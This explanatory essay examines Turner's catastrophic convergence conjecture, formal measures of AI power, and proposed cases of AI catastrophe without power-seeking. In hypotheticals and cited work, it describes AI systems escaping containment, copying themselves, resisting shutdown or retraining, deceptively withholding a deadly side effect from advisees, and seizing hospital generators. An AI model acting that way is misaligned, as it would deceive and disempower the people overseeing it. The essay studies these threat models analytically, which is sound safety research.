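# Proposed Cases of AI Catastrophe Without Power-Seeking

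## The conjecture and what would count against it

The catastrophic convergence conjecture, from AI safety research, is that an AI system with the wrong goal would be disastrous for people because gaining power would help it reach its goal, more or less whatever that goal was. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), proposed it in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, part of a series of illustrated essays on what it means for an event to affect someone. Daniel Filan, interviewing Turner for the podcast AXRP (2021), introduced him as a graduate student at Oregon State University who analyses AI agents by the range of goals they can achieve.

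The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. In the usual telling, it escapes confinement, refuses to let anyone switch it off and takes over the world, all because doing so leads to more paperclips. It acts against people because they are in its way, not out of ill will.

People who doubt the conjecture point to catastrophes that seem possible without power-seeking. An AI might poison a sea while meeting a production target, or make one terrible mistake in a job that people had given it, without trying to gain more control than it already had. Whether such cases count against Turner's conjecture depends on exactly what he claimed, and his wording can be read in more than one way.

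### Goals, power and catastrophe

Loosely speaking, an AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what people want. Turner gives a tighter definition using terms from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by scoring what they do. A reward function assigns the scores. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation it could meet, and an optimal policy earns the highest score available. An AI that makes mistakes does not follow an optimal policy. Turner calls a reward function aligned if all of its "Blackwell-optimal" policies do what people want. A Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal as the agent gives more and more weight to future scores. A single bad policy among these makes the function unaligned, so the label covers a great many goals, including harmless ones.

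The definition depends on how the policy affects people, not on what the AI intends. Turner calls this impact alignment, as opposed to intent alignment. He first framed the conjecture in terms of "outer alignment" (roughly, whether people specify the right objective) and later called that a mistake.

Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current position. In reinforcement learning, it is the largest total reward the agent could still collect. In the copy of the essay on his site, Turner illustrates the idea with a stolen settlement. One person builds it, and another catches the builder off guard, fortifies the place and hires goons to keep the builder out. The thief can now farm the land and trade its goods, which the builder no longer can. Drinking water is scarce for both of them because the river beside the fortress is polluted, so nobody has gained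 the water.

Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is a form of power in this sense, since it helps with nearly any goal.

Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want, and an objective catastrophe as one that does this to many different agents. His example is an asteroid strike. Before the impact, an AI, a human and a trout can all survive and look at blue things, and the AI and the human can also build red cubes. Afterwards, none of them can do any of these things. The agents need not exist for the loss to be objective. Turner writes in a footnote that breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live there, whether or not the tank has a fish in it.

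### The conjecture and the argument for it

The conjecture is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Power-seeking here means acting to gain or keep power because power serves the agent's goal.

The reasoning starts from the default future, the one an agent would get if it did little. For most goals, some other future would be better, so more control over the future is useful. Control is also scarce. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for gaining power. They fight even though their reward functions are identical, because each could achieve more of its possible goals with the resources the other holds. Few agents would value power for itself, but Turner thinks agents that don't would also compete for resources.

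He then derives the conjecture from two supporting claims. The first is that as long as humanity still controls the future, its long-term attainable utility is reasonably high, meaning it has not suffered a catastrophe. The second is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take control away from people only in order to gain power for its own goal.

The claim about people rests on a view of human goals. Turner grants that anything could be a catastrophe for some conceivable agent. Tying a shoe would be catastrophic for an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. He argues that human goals don't contain conditions like this. In his view, people with energy, resources, time and competence can build a better future after most setbacks. This is partly because what they value adds up across places and times, so a bad event in one place does not stop them from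 improving another. It is also partly because they care more about the state of the universe than about its exact history.

A difficult case for the conjecture is a trauma that leaves only humans unable to get what they want, which looks like a catastrophe specific to human values. Turner replies that people damaged in this way would also become worse at other goals, such as building red cubes, looking at blue things and staying alive. They would have lost power in general, so the example shows that human psychology is fragile without showing that human goals are. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the essay, suggested that many values may themselves be ways of keeping options open. For example, a life spent repeating one perfect experience might repel people because someone living that way could not ward off disasters. Turner thought this was at least partly right.

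He was "fairly sure" of the claim about agents. In a note on his older post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he restated that unless an agent has an "evil" goal, it has an incentive to hurt people only as a means to something else.

Both supporting claims could be true and a catastrophe could still happen without power-seeking. If the claim about people is right, a catastrophe requires that people lose control of the future, but the claim about agents deals only with control that an agent takes from them. People can also lose control without anyone taking it, as they would after an asteroid strike, and an AI could in principle cause that sort of loss. Turner addresses this possibility by writing that agents do not seem to have reasons, apart from power-seeking, to harm people very badly. He may be right, but he gives little argument for this, and a good counterexample would supply such a reason.

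### Where the conjecture applies

Turner marked out the territory of the conjecture with some care, and a number of quick objections land outside it.

The conjecture is about optimal policies. An AI that mismanages a power grid and so triggers a nuclear war is Turner's own example of a catastrophe with a different cause, and he does not regard it as a problem, since his subject is why the best policy for a goal would be a catastrophic one. The restriction makes the conjecture easier to defend and less informative about real systems, all of which make mistakes. In the essay that closes the series, Turner acknowledges as much about the theorems behind his view of power: they apply to optimal policies in environments that the agent can observe completely, which he says is not realistic, though he still finds them informative. (Other writers doubt that theorems of this kind show that AIs will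 seek power at all.)

The conjecture is about a single smart AI system acting on the world. Turner sets aside what he calls structural risk, the wider consequences of many people deploying similar agents. A disaster caused by the interaction of a thousand trading programs, each harmless by itself, would therefore not be evidence for or against the conjecture.

The conjecture is also limited to the real world, or a setting of similar complexity with several agents in it. It does not cover simple settings such as noughts and crosses, where the optimal policy involves no takeover. Turner later took this point much further with a thought experiment. Suppose that the universe consists of two halves with no causal contact, with people in the left half and an AI with a badly specified goal in the right. Alignment is still difficult, because human values are still complicated and an incomplete goal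 still produces a poor result in the AI's half. Yet an AI that considers only what its actions cause has no reason to seek power over the people or to kill them, because neither side can affect the other. The danger from power-seeking therefore depends on the environment as well as on the goal. The people in this thought experiment are safe from the AI, so it contains no catastrophe of the kind that critics need, but it shows that misalignment does not logically imply seeking power over people.

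Finally, Turner claims only a tendency, and he lists exceptions. Some unaligned goals are harmless. For example, if a reward function makes inaction the only optimal policy, an AI that follows it will do nothing. And some goals are catastrophic for reasons other than power-seeking. An AI that values harming people for its own sake has a reason to harm them even if doing so gains it no power.

Even an AI with the inaction goal, the apparently harmless exception, could be part of a catastrophe. A commenter who goes by Pattern pointed out that if someone gave this goal to the system that protects the Earth from asteroids, or shut that system down at a critical time, doing so could itself be the catastrophic act. An AI that does nothing can hardly be seeking power. Pattern reasonably places the fault in the human decision, but the example shows that the harm from an AI's inaction depends heavily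 on what people have come to rely on it for.

Turner put his own confidence in the conjecture at 70%.

Turner has since added a disclaimer to the essay, which throughout treats reward functions as specifying goals. He now calls that a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of how AI works. On his later view, reward changes an AI during training, much as a learning rate does (the setting that governs how far each example shifts the system), and the AI need not end up wanting reward. In *Reward Is Not The Optimization Target*, to which the disclaimer refers, Turner imagines an AI whose training has strengthened its thoughts about trash. The AI learns that pressing a certain button would trigger the reward mechanism, but it has no motive to press it, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about obtaining reward.

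The conjecture survives the correction if "goal" means whatever the AI in fact pursues. But an argument that begins with a reward function now needs an extra step. Even if perfectly maximising a company's output would wreck a river basin, one must still show that an AI trained on that reward function would pursue output so single-mindedly. Turner's critics have to show this, and so does Turner when he argues that such an AI would seek power.

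### Three readings

"Tend to … because of" can be read in at least three ways. On the universal reading, the strictest, every catastrophe from an unaligned goal involves power-seeking. On the majority reading, most of them do. On the counterfactual reading, unaligned goals would produce few catastrophes if AIs had no incentive to seek power.

One coherent case is enough to refute the universal reading, and Turner himself gives two, the mismanaged power grid and the AI that values harm. Another such case, on its own, would only disprove a claim that Turner has already rejected in print.

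A narrower version of the conjecture deserves more attention. Joe Collman, commenting on Turner's essay, proposed that Turner really means that if the optimal policy for a goal that is not evil is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. Because Collman's version omits "tend to", a single counterexample would refute it. In that counterexample, the goal must not value harm, the AI must be doing what is best by that goal rather than blundering, and the harm must come about by some route other than power. The power-grid example fails the second condition because it involves a blunder.

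The majority reading is a claim about proportions, so a single scenario cannot refute it. A critic would have to describe a whole class of goals whose optimal policies are catastrophic for reasons other than power-seeking, and then show that this class makes up a large share of the catastrophic goals. Turner does not say how to count goals, but he explains "tend to" by saying that, realistically, power-seeking is why anyone worries about catastrophe in the first place. This suggests weighting goals by how likely people are to build an AI that has them. Under that weighting, a single type of goal could be enough to refute the claim if companies and governments were very likely to pursue it, while a large number of exotic goals might not matter at all.

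The counterfactual reading is the one with practical consequences, and Collman's main point is that Turner's sentence does not imply it. He compares it with the claim that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen. That claim is true, but it does not follow that they would tend to live if they had oxygen, because the lack of air pressure would still kill them.

The same could hold for an AI. Suppose that the best policy for some goal is to seize control of industry and then use it to strip the planet. Power-seeking explains that catastrophe. But if the AI could still strip a good part of the planet with the machines it already runs, removing its incentive to seize anything would not prevent a catastrophe. To refute the counterfactual reading, then, a critic has to show that a good many unaligned goals would remain catastrophic without the incentive to gain power.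 The critic can count AIs that would have sought power if the incentive had remained. This makes the counterfactual reading easier to refute than the majority reading, and it could be false while the majority reading is true. If most catastrophes had nothing to do with power-seeking, however, both readings would be false, because removing the incentive would leave most catastrophes in place.

Collman worried that people would defend the weak interpretation and then draw conclusions that need the strong one, which is what makes the conjecture useful. Turner draws this kind of conclusion in the next essay of the series. He says that if the conjecture is right, an AI with a disincentive to gain power has no incentive to disrupt what other agents can achieve, even when it does not know who they are or what they want. Collman's reworded version would justify this inference. If power-seeking lies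 behind every catastrophic optimal policy for a goal that is not evil, then such a goal cannot have a catastrophic optimal policy if it gives no incentive to seek power. Turner's published sentence says only "tend to", so it does not guarantee this. Turner also allowed for some doubt. Assuming the conjecture is true, he put the chance that an idealised penalty on gaining power would prevent catastrophe at 85%, whereas a guarantee would have made it 100%.

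A further difficulty is that the same story can often be described in two ways. Victoria Krakovna, who researches side effects (changes in the world that an AI's objective neither rewards nor penalises), told AXRP (2021) that many catastrophic outcomes can be seen as side effects. Her example was the paperclip maximiser, which converts the Earth into paperclips as a side effect of pursuing its goal. Turner tells the same story as one about power. He has written that there seems to be a clean division between catastrophes that a goal encourages directly and those it encourages through power-seeking, though he added that Krakovna offers intuitions in the other direction. If the leading example of power-seeking can also be described as a side effect, then calling a disaster a side effect does not show that power-seeking was absent.

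### What the definition of catastrophe settles in advance

Some of the conjecture's appeal comes from its definitions. If a catastrophe is defined as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want, then it follows, without any facts about AI, that every catastrophe reduces that ability, whether it is a robot takeover or an asteroid strike.

Showing that this is a loss of power takes one more step, because power covers a wide range of goals, while catastrophe is defined only by one's own. An event might frustrate everything people care about and still leave them able to do many things they don't care about. Turner closes this gap by arguing that human goals are sturdy. If nearly all human catastrophes are objective, they also take away people's ability to do things they don't care about, such as building red cubes. Nearly every catastrophe would then be a loss of human power.

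A catastrophe can take power from humanity without giving any to an AI. In Turner's drawing of a paperclip maximiser's takeover, the bars for the attainable utility of people and trout are nearly empty, while the AI's own bar overflows. In his drawings of an asteroid strike, all the bars fall together. So a defender of the conjecture who says that a poisoned ocean disempowered humanity is only repeating that it was a catastrophe. For the conjecture to explain the case, the AI must have had a reason to gain or keep power, and that reason must have led to the harm.

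Turner quotes an earlier passage in which Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, distinguishes the two main factors that determine how much of the universe's resources people end up with. The first is whether anyone at all can still use them, which a severe nuclear winter might prevent. The second is the long-term balance of power between people and AIs, which she expected to make up most of the alignment problem. The proposed counterexamples involve the first factor, because everyone loses in them.

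Andrew Jacob Sauer raised a different objection to the definition. He commented that even an asteroid strike is not bad by every measure people care about, because it ends torture. An AI that aimed at the opposite of human values would be far worse, and using the same word for both hides the difference. He suspected that "catastrophe" in Turner's sense was really about wresting control from humans, which would happen even if a friendly AI took over. He also argued that if someone is about to release an evil AI and you have a paperclip maximiser in a box, you should let the paperclip maximiser out, even though this turns a probable catastrophe into a certain one.

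Turner agreed about the choice. He replied that he had never meant that a catastrophe is the worst possible outcome, and that a category can be useful even if its members differ in degree, just as many outcomes can be good without all being perfect. He disagreed about the friendly AI, because building a powerful agent that helps you get what you want does not destroy your ability to get it, and so is not a catastrophe by his definition. He is plainly right about this. Sauer's complaint about degree is harder to dismiss, because the definition does not measure severity in deaths or money. It only sets a threshold past which people can no longer get what they want, and that threshold is very high. If a disaster killed millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild, it is doubtful that Turner would have to count it. Critics who cite a large accident have to say which threshold they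 mean.

Martín Soto disputed the premise that human values contain no event-specific catastrophes. Turner had argued that if people's goals were so delicate, learning of some past event could partially ruin the entire universe for them forever, which he thought did not sound realistic. Soto thought it did, and pointed to how strongly people disvalue extreme suffering and how they regret the Holocaust, even while they accept that one has to look forward. He agreed that no past event differs in kind from all the good still to come, if that was all Turner meant. But a sum can include a negative term so large that nothing achievable outweighs it, and Soto thinks most people's preferences work like that.

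If Soto is right, an AI could do something terrible enough to spoil the total while people kept full control of what came next. Attainable utility would not reflect this, because it measures what an agent can still achieve, and the suffering would already be in the past. Turner could correctly answer that this was not a catastrophe by his definition, but the people affected might reasonably reply that the definition left out what they minded most. Soto's comment therefore does not refute the conjecture as stated, but it does give a reason to doubt that keeping control of the future is all that matters to people. The claim about people in Turner's argument depends heavily on that assumption.

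### The three kinds of case

Critics use three kinds of cases to try to show that an AI could cause great harm and gain nothing by it. In the first, an AI pursues a narrow objective, such as output or yield, and irreversibly damages the environment as a side effect. In the second, people have put an AI in charge of a critical system, and it makes a grave error with the authority they gave it. In the third, an AI accidentally releases a hazard that spreads on its own, such as a pathogen or malware.

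## How to tell whether an AI gained power

All three kinds of case depend on the claim that the AI did not gain power. Checking that claim requires a measure of power that can be applied separately to the AI and to people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; presented at NeurIPS 2021) proposed such a measure.

### Power as an average over goals

The setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An agent in state s has the power

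POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

The reward function R represents one possible goal, and R(s) is the score for state s under that goal. The optimal value V(s, γ) is the agent's attainable utility for that goal from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. E is an average over a distribution of reward functions, with each weighted by its probability.

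The formula subtracts R(s), the reward an agent receives just for being in its current state, because that reward is not a sign of control. The agent's total reward also grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient, so the formula multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to scale the total back to the size of one step's reward. For example, if an agent will receive 0.6 at every future step, the scaled total is 0.6.

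Turner and colleagues define one action as more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states where the agent has more power. An agent can therefore seek power without ending up with more than it had. For example, if one action leads to shutdown and another lets the agent carry on as before, carrying on is the more power-seeking choice.

The best policy for a goal is not always the power-seeking one. In one of the paper's small environments, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, but the probability that north is the best first move is only one in three. North keeps more end states within reach, but for most goals it is a detour. Showing that an action was the best one for an AI's goal is therefore not enough to show that the AI was seeking power.

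### Three losses that look alike

A made-up example shows how the measure separates a takeover from other disasters. Suppose a very patient agent can choose one of k end states and will stay there permanently. The reward of each end state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent chooses the state with the highest reward, so its power is the average value of the highest of k random numbers. The chance that all k numbers fall below x is x^k, so the highest averages k/(k + 1).

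One option therefore gives a power of 1/2, two give 2/3, and three give 3/4. An agent with one option has no choice, so the lowest possible power in this example is 1/2, which is the reward an agent can expect by luck alone.

Now let people and an AI start with three options each, and let people lose two of theirs.

| Event | People's power | AI's options | AI's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure: the AI takes the two options | 0.75 to 0.50 | 3 to 5 | 0.75 to 0.83 |
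| Asteroid-like event: both sides lose | 0.75 to 0.50 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.50 |
| Damage that misses the AI | 0.75 to 0.50 | 3 to 3 | 0.75 to 0.75 |

People are equally badly off in every row, but the AI gains power only in the seizure case. When the damage misses the AI, it can do nothing, on these numbers, that it could not do before. A defender of the conjecture might object that its position relative to people has still improved, with 0.75 against their 0.50, and that this could matter in a later conflict.

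In the seizure, the AI takes two options from people, but people lose 0.25 while the AI gains only 0.08, because each extra option adds less than the one before. The size of a harm is therefore a poor guide to how much power an AI gained from it.

The verdicts do not depend on this scale. Turner and colleagues compare their measure with an older one called empowerment, which in a simple world without chance is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also measures power in bits. On a logarithmic scale, people's power in the example falls from 1.58 bits to zero, and the power of the AI that seizes their options rises from 1.58 to 2.32. The seizure is still the only case in which the AI gains power.

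### When options are hard to count

The example works because its options are distinct and easy to count. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how counting can go wrong when options are nearly alike. He imagines replacing an AI's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. Because Dreamland contains so many options, the theorems of Turner and colleagues imply that most goals should favour going there. In the example above, a thousand such states would give the AI a power of 0.999. Thorstad is sympathetic to the reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the states are and value them similarly, but he points out that this reply abandons the argument from counting options. At the least, nobody should record a power gain just because the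 same outcome has been described in a thousand ways.

The result also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest power. Turner and colleagues address this by swapping rewards between states. Suppose everything an agent can do from one state has a counterpart among the things it can do from a second state. Then, for at least half of the ways of reassigning the rewards, the second state, which offers the wider choice, gives at least as much power as the first.

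That settles the matter when one set of options contains a copy of the other, but in many comparisons neither set does. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) represents power by the outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. For instance, an AI that traded a large budget for access to a laboratory might have gained or lost power, depending on the goals considered. Tarsney thinks power is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. So the measure helps least with small changes that add some options and remove others, and many of the proposed counterexamples involve such changes.

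Another problem is that the formula assumes the agent follows the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their second version of the measure uses the best policy the agent knows about instead. Their example has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding a single right action among an astronomical number of wrong ones. An agent that acts at random gets the average of one draw. Once it has learned everything except how to reach the two hidden states, it gets the best of three draws, and with complete knowledge it gets the best of five.

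With the random rewards used above, learning alone raises that agent's power from 0.50 to 0.75 to 0.83. The last increase is as large as the AI's gain in the seizure, yet the agent took nothing from anyone. Any AI that gets better at its job gains power in this sense. When judging a disaster, it makes more sense to count only the access, resources or authority the AI acquired, not what it learned to do with what it already had.

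### Two parties in one world

The formula describes one agent and does not separately represent other agents with their own goals. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. The table above avoids this problem because it lists each side's options separately, as if neither side could interfere with the other.

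midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, took a first step towards filling the gap. They define a player's power as the best reward the player can expect, averaged over possible goals, given how everyone else behaves. In the copy of the essay on TurnTrout's site, the example is a team project. Your power over the result is greatest if your teammates carry out your orders and smallest if they sabotage you. By this definition, people can lose power simply because an AI starts to behave differently, even if the AI acquires nothing.

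Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to a fixed amount, so one player can gain only if another loses. The players' powers add up to at least that amount, and equal it only when each player is responding optimally to the others. Two beginners at chess both have the power to win, because a perfect player in either seat would beat the other beginner. As the beginners improve, each makes fewer mistakes for the other to exploit, and their total power shrinks. The essay calls this tendency power-scarcity and links it to the catastrophic convergence conjecture, because it suggests that capable agents will find power worth fighting over.

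The proof covers only players whose goals are directly opposed. The essay suggests that when all players want the same thing, each can have as much power as in their best case. If an AI runs a factory and is indifferent to the sea, its goals and those of the people who fish there are neither directly opposed nor identical, so their loss doesn't prove that the AI gained power.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines power separately for a person and an AI adviser. The person's power is what they can guarantee themselves whatever messages the adviser sends. The adviser's power is how far it moves the person from what they would otherwise have done. By this definition, an AI that only gives advice, and controls no machine or bank account, can have a good deal of power. A search for hidden gains in power therefore has to include influence over people.

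Measures can also disagree about how much power people have lost. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that a person's power should rise when ability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose a person's chances of achieving two goals change from 60% and 40% to 100% and 0%. The person has gained power under this rule, but the average of the two chances is still 50%.

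### Power-seeking as behaviour

Nobody can work out the formula for a real power station or an AI with internet access. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focuses instead on what an AI does. It defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts by an AI to gain and maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, that arise from problems with its objectives.

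The word "active" excludes damage that merely spreads. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to avoid the clean-up. The clause about objectives excludes mistakes. If an AI trying to make money on the stock market misjudges a share price, its designers did not intend the loss, but the AI was pursuing the right aim.

The signs Carlsmith lists include an AI breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, obtaining money or extra computing resources, making backup copies of itself, misleading people about its goals, and resisting attempts to monitor it, retrain it or switch it off. Others are easier to miss, such as getting people to do things for it or increasing their reliance on it. Each sign counts only when the designers did not intend it, since a backup copy, for example, may be routine maintenance.

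He also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps, but they learned to take them and lock them in their own room because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. An AI can also benefit by destroying something that others would have used against it. Damage that doesn't seem to affect an AI is therefore worth examining, because it may have removed an opponent.

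Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning went into the hiders' behaviour. This matters under the stricter standard in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where he counts an AI as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. He applies the same framework to milder behaviour, such as interfering with shutdown. A habit acquired in training would not qualify if the AI made no such prediction.

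The fact that power would be useful to an AI does not show that the AI sought it. In another essay, Carlsmith considers an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. She would like the money, but she may also like her job, dislike lying and stealing, fear getting caught and not want to live on the run. An AI may also lack the time to seek power. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, it may not have time to break into other computers, even if they would be helpful in principle.

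### Five questions to ask of a case

None of these writers gives a procedure for working out what part power played in a described disaster. The five-question test below borrows from their work, but they did not propose it.

1. Did people grant the AI the means by which it did the harm?
2. Did the AI gain anything beyond that grant?
3. Would the harm still have happened if something had blocked every such gain?
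4. Did the AI pursue the gain because it served its goal?
5. Did the AI resist correction?

Granted power is the access, resources or authority that people gave the AI before the harm began. A grant covers only what people meant the AI to have, so it excludes a password that someone carelessly left in a file. Intentions can be unclear, as Carlsmith acknowledges about his own definition. Designers may deploy a system even though they expect it to do something they don't want, and they may never have considered some situations. If no one can say what the grant covered, it is uncertain whether the AI gained power.

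An AI gains power when it acquires access, resources or authority beyond what it was granted, whether or not it aimed to. For example, if a faulty software update gave an AI control of a second factory, the AI would gain power without seeking it. In this test, a trained habit should count as power-seeking just as much as a deliberate plan, because Turner's conjecture is about incentives, and an incentive can shape behaviour through training even if the AI never thinks about power.

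The necessity question, whether the harm would have happened without the AI gaining power, best distinguishes the cases. An AI may gain extra access on the way to a disaster it would have caused without that access. Such a case is still evidence against the counterfactual reading of the conjecture, but the evidence is imperfect because an AI with no incentive to seek power might have behaved differently from the start.

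The question about correction is there because an AI can seek power by keeping what it already has. If it blocks operators who try to stop it, the harm from then on depends on power it kept against their wishes, even if it gained nothing new. Hiding its activity from people counts as resistance in this sense, but being too fast for them to stop does not.

A critic's best example is therefore an AI that did all the harm with power it had been given and let people correct it. The example is much weaker if the harm would not have happened without additional power that the AI gained. If the AI gained that power by accident, the example only partly supports the critic, because the harm still depended on the AI gaining power, even though it didn't seek it.

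### A broad and a narrow meaning of power

The answers still depend on what counts as power. Carlsmith describes an AI that controls an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. Carlsmith calls this behavior misaligned but not power-seeking, and he thinks it is much less dangerous for that reason.

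In a broad sense, an AI gains power whenever it becomes better placed to reach its own goal. Thorstad reads Turner and colleagues in roughly this way. He replies that it would be unsurprising if AIs sought power in this sense, and that it does not follow that they would disempower humanity, because an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. The grid AI gains power in this sense when it opens the switch that cuts off town B, because it becomes better placed to light town A. But every successful action would count as gaining power in the same way, so the conjecture could have no counterexamples and would not help identify which AIs are dangerous.

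The formula gives this result only if the AI's actual goal is the only one in the average. With many goals, opening a switch that the AI can close again makes almost no difference to its power. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, its power in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for a patient agent with a γ of 0.99.

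A narrow meaning of power, which covers only what an AI takes by force or hacking, has the opposite problem of excluding too much. Suppose town B has already lost electricity and its hospital is running on backup generators. The AI asks the engineer on duty for control of the generators, the engineer agrees, and the AI diverts their output to town A. Under the narrow meaning, the AI has gained no power, because it used no force and hacked nothing. Yet it now controls machines that nobody had put in its charge when the harm began, and it could use them for many other purposes.

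The five questions give a more useful answer. People had granted the AI control of the switch but not the generators. If the engineer had refused the AI's request for the generators, town B would still have been dark, but the hospital would have kept its lights on. The AI asked for them because their output served its goal, so it sought that gain in power. If engineers tried to reconnect town B and the AI opened the switch again, the rest of the blackout would depend on the AI's refusal to give up power over the switch. A critic of the conjecture could fairly cite the first hours of the blackout as a counterexample, but not the hospital's loss of electricity.

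## Irreversible environmental damage from a narrow objective

The best-known environmental example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a World Economic Forum interview, *What is AI?* (2022), he imagines people telling a very capable AI to reverse ocean acidification, which happens as seawater absorbs carbon dioxide from the air. The AI finds a catalytic reaction that does this very efficiently but "consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere", and people die slowly and unpleasantly over several hours.

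Russell is criticizing the practice of giving AI systems a fixed objective. If someone added atmospheric oxygen to the objective, the reaction might poison the fish instead. If they then added the fish, the seaweed might die, and so on. The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, a summary of his 2021 Reith Lectures, sets the story at a future climate conference, COP36. The people asking the AI for help have already allowed for the pitfalls of narrow objectives, but it still finds the reaction that uses up the oxygen.

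The loss of oxygen is a side effect, and nobody in the story loses control of anything to the AI, so the example appeals to critics of Turner's conjecture. But Russell does not say who makes the catalyst or puts it in the sea, and whether the example involves power-seeking depends largely on that.

### The quantities involved

Russell gives no figures beyond the quarter. The estimates below are rough calculations from standard values for the atmosphere and the ocean.

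| Quantity | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Oxygen in the atmosphere | 1,200 trillion tonnes |
| A quarter of that oxygen | 300 trillion tonnes |
| Oxygen that burning fossil fuels uses in a year | 40 billion tonnes |
| Oxygen dissolved in the whole ocean | 7 trillion tonnes |
| Oxygen each square metre of sea would have to absorb | 830 kilograms |
| Catalyst in the top 100 metres of sea, at one microgram per litre | 36 million tonnes |

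Burning fossil fuels at today's rate would take about 7,500 years to use up a quarter of the oxygen.

Losing a quarter of the oxygen would also do less immediate harm to people than Russell says. Breathing at sea level would be like breathing at 2,400 metres today, which is higher than Mexico City and lower than Bogotá. Breathing in La Paz would be like breathing at about 5,700 metres, higher than any permanent town. To kill most people at sea level within hours, the reaction would have to use up about 60% of the oxygen. Fish would be at risk much sooner. The sea holds so much less oxygen than the air that a reaction in the water could suffocate most of them while the air had barely changed.

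The chemistry is also a problem. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up, but the oxygen still has to combine with something. Combining it with carbon would take about 110 trillion tonnes of carbon, more than 200 times what people have burned in fossil fuels, and the resulting carbon dioxide would make the sea more acidic. Nitrogen is plentiful, but its reaction with oxygen and seawater produces dilute nitric acid, which would also worsen acidification. In their 1923 textbook on thermodynamics, Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall hoped that no catalyst for this reaction would ever arise in nature. Metallic magnesium would take up oxygen and leave an alkali behind, but it does not occur in nature.

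This doesn't undermine Russell's argument, which requires only that some remedy have a terrible side effect, but it does affect how quickly the harm could happen. Wind and waves carry perhaps 30 to 40 grams of oxygen a day into each square metre of sea, even if the water below has none. At that rate, losing a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen would take sixty years or more, unless the reaction were fast enough to pull oxygen through the surface film more quickly. The fall would be about 200 times as steep as the current one of about four parts per million a year, which instruments already detect, so people would notice it early.

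Deployment would be a large but conceivable industrial project. Saving Seafood describes a trial in which scientists pumped about 16,200 gallons of sodium hydroxide, or lye, into the ocean to study a treatment for warming and acidification. Undoing human-caused acidification with lye would take roughly 600 billion tonnes, or more than four billion trials of that size. A catalyst would need far less material because each molecule works repeatedly, but 36 million tonnes would still require factories, ships and a great deal of money.

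### Who puts the remedy in the sea

Suppose the AI only gives advice. The conference asks for a remedy, the AI describes the catalyst, and governments manufacture it and send out the ships. This looks like a strong counterexample on the five questions set out earlier. The AI relies only on people's willingness to listen to it. It acquires no money, machines or authority, so there is no acquisition for anyone to block. If the catalyst persists in the water, nobody can stop the reaction after the release, but this is not because the AI resists.

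The case's weakness is that it depends on what the AI knew about the effect on oxygen. If the AI told the delegates and they went ahead, the disaster was mainly their decision. If it never worked out the effect, the case is still an example of catastrophe without power-seeking. The AI could miss the effect and still follow an optimal policy, because oxygen doesn't affect its score.

But the AI might have known about the danger and kept quiet because the delegates would have refused if warned. It would then have gained influence they had not granted, since they had asked for advice, not deception. The harm would have depended on that influence, because honest advice would have prevented the release. The same governments send out the same ships in both cases, but the reason the AI's report lacked a warning is different.

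A capable AI that wanted the sea to become less acidic would have a reason to keep quiet. If disclosure leads to refusal, the best policy for its goal is not to disclose. The critic therefore needs a narrower goal. An AI that aims only to produce the highest-scoring proposal, and is indifferent to whether anyone carries it out, gains nothing by deceiving the people who read it. (Russell's preferred design would avoid the problem differently. He told the World Economic Forum that an AI unsure of its objective would ask permission before it got rid of the oxygen.)

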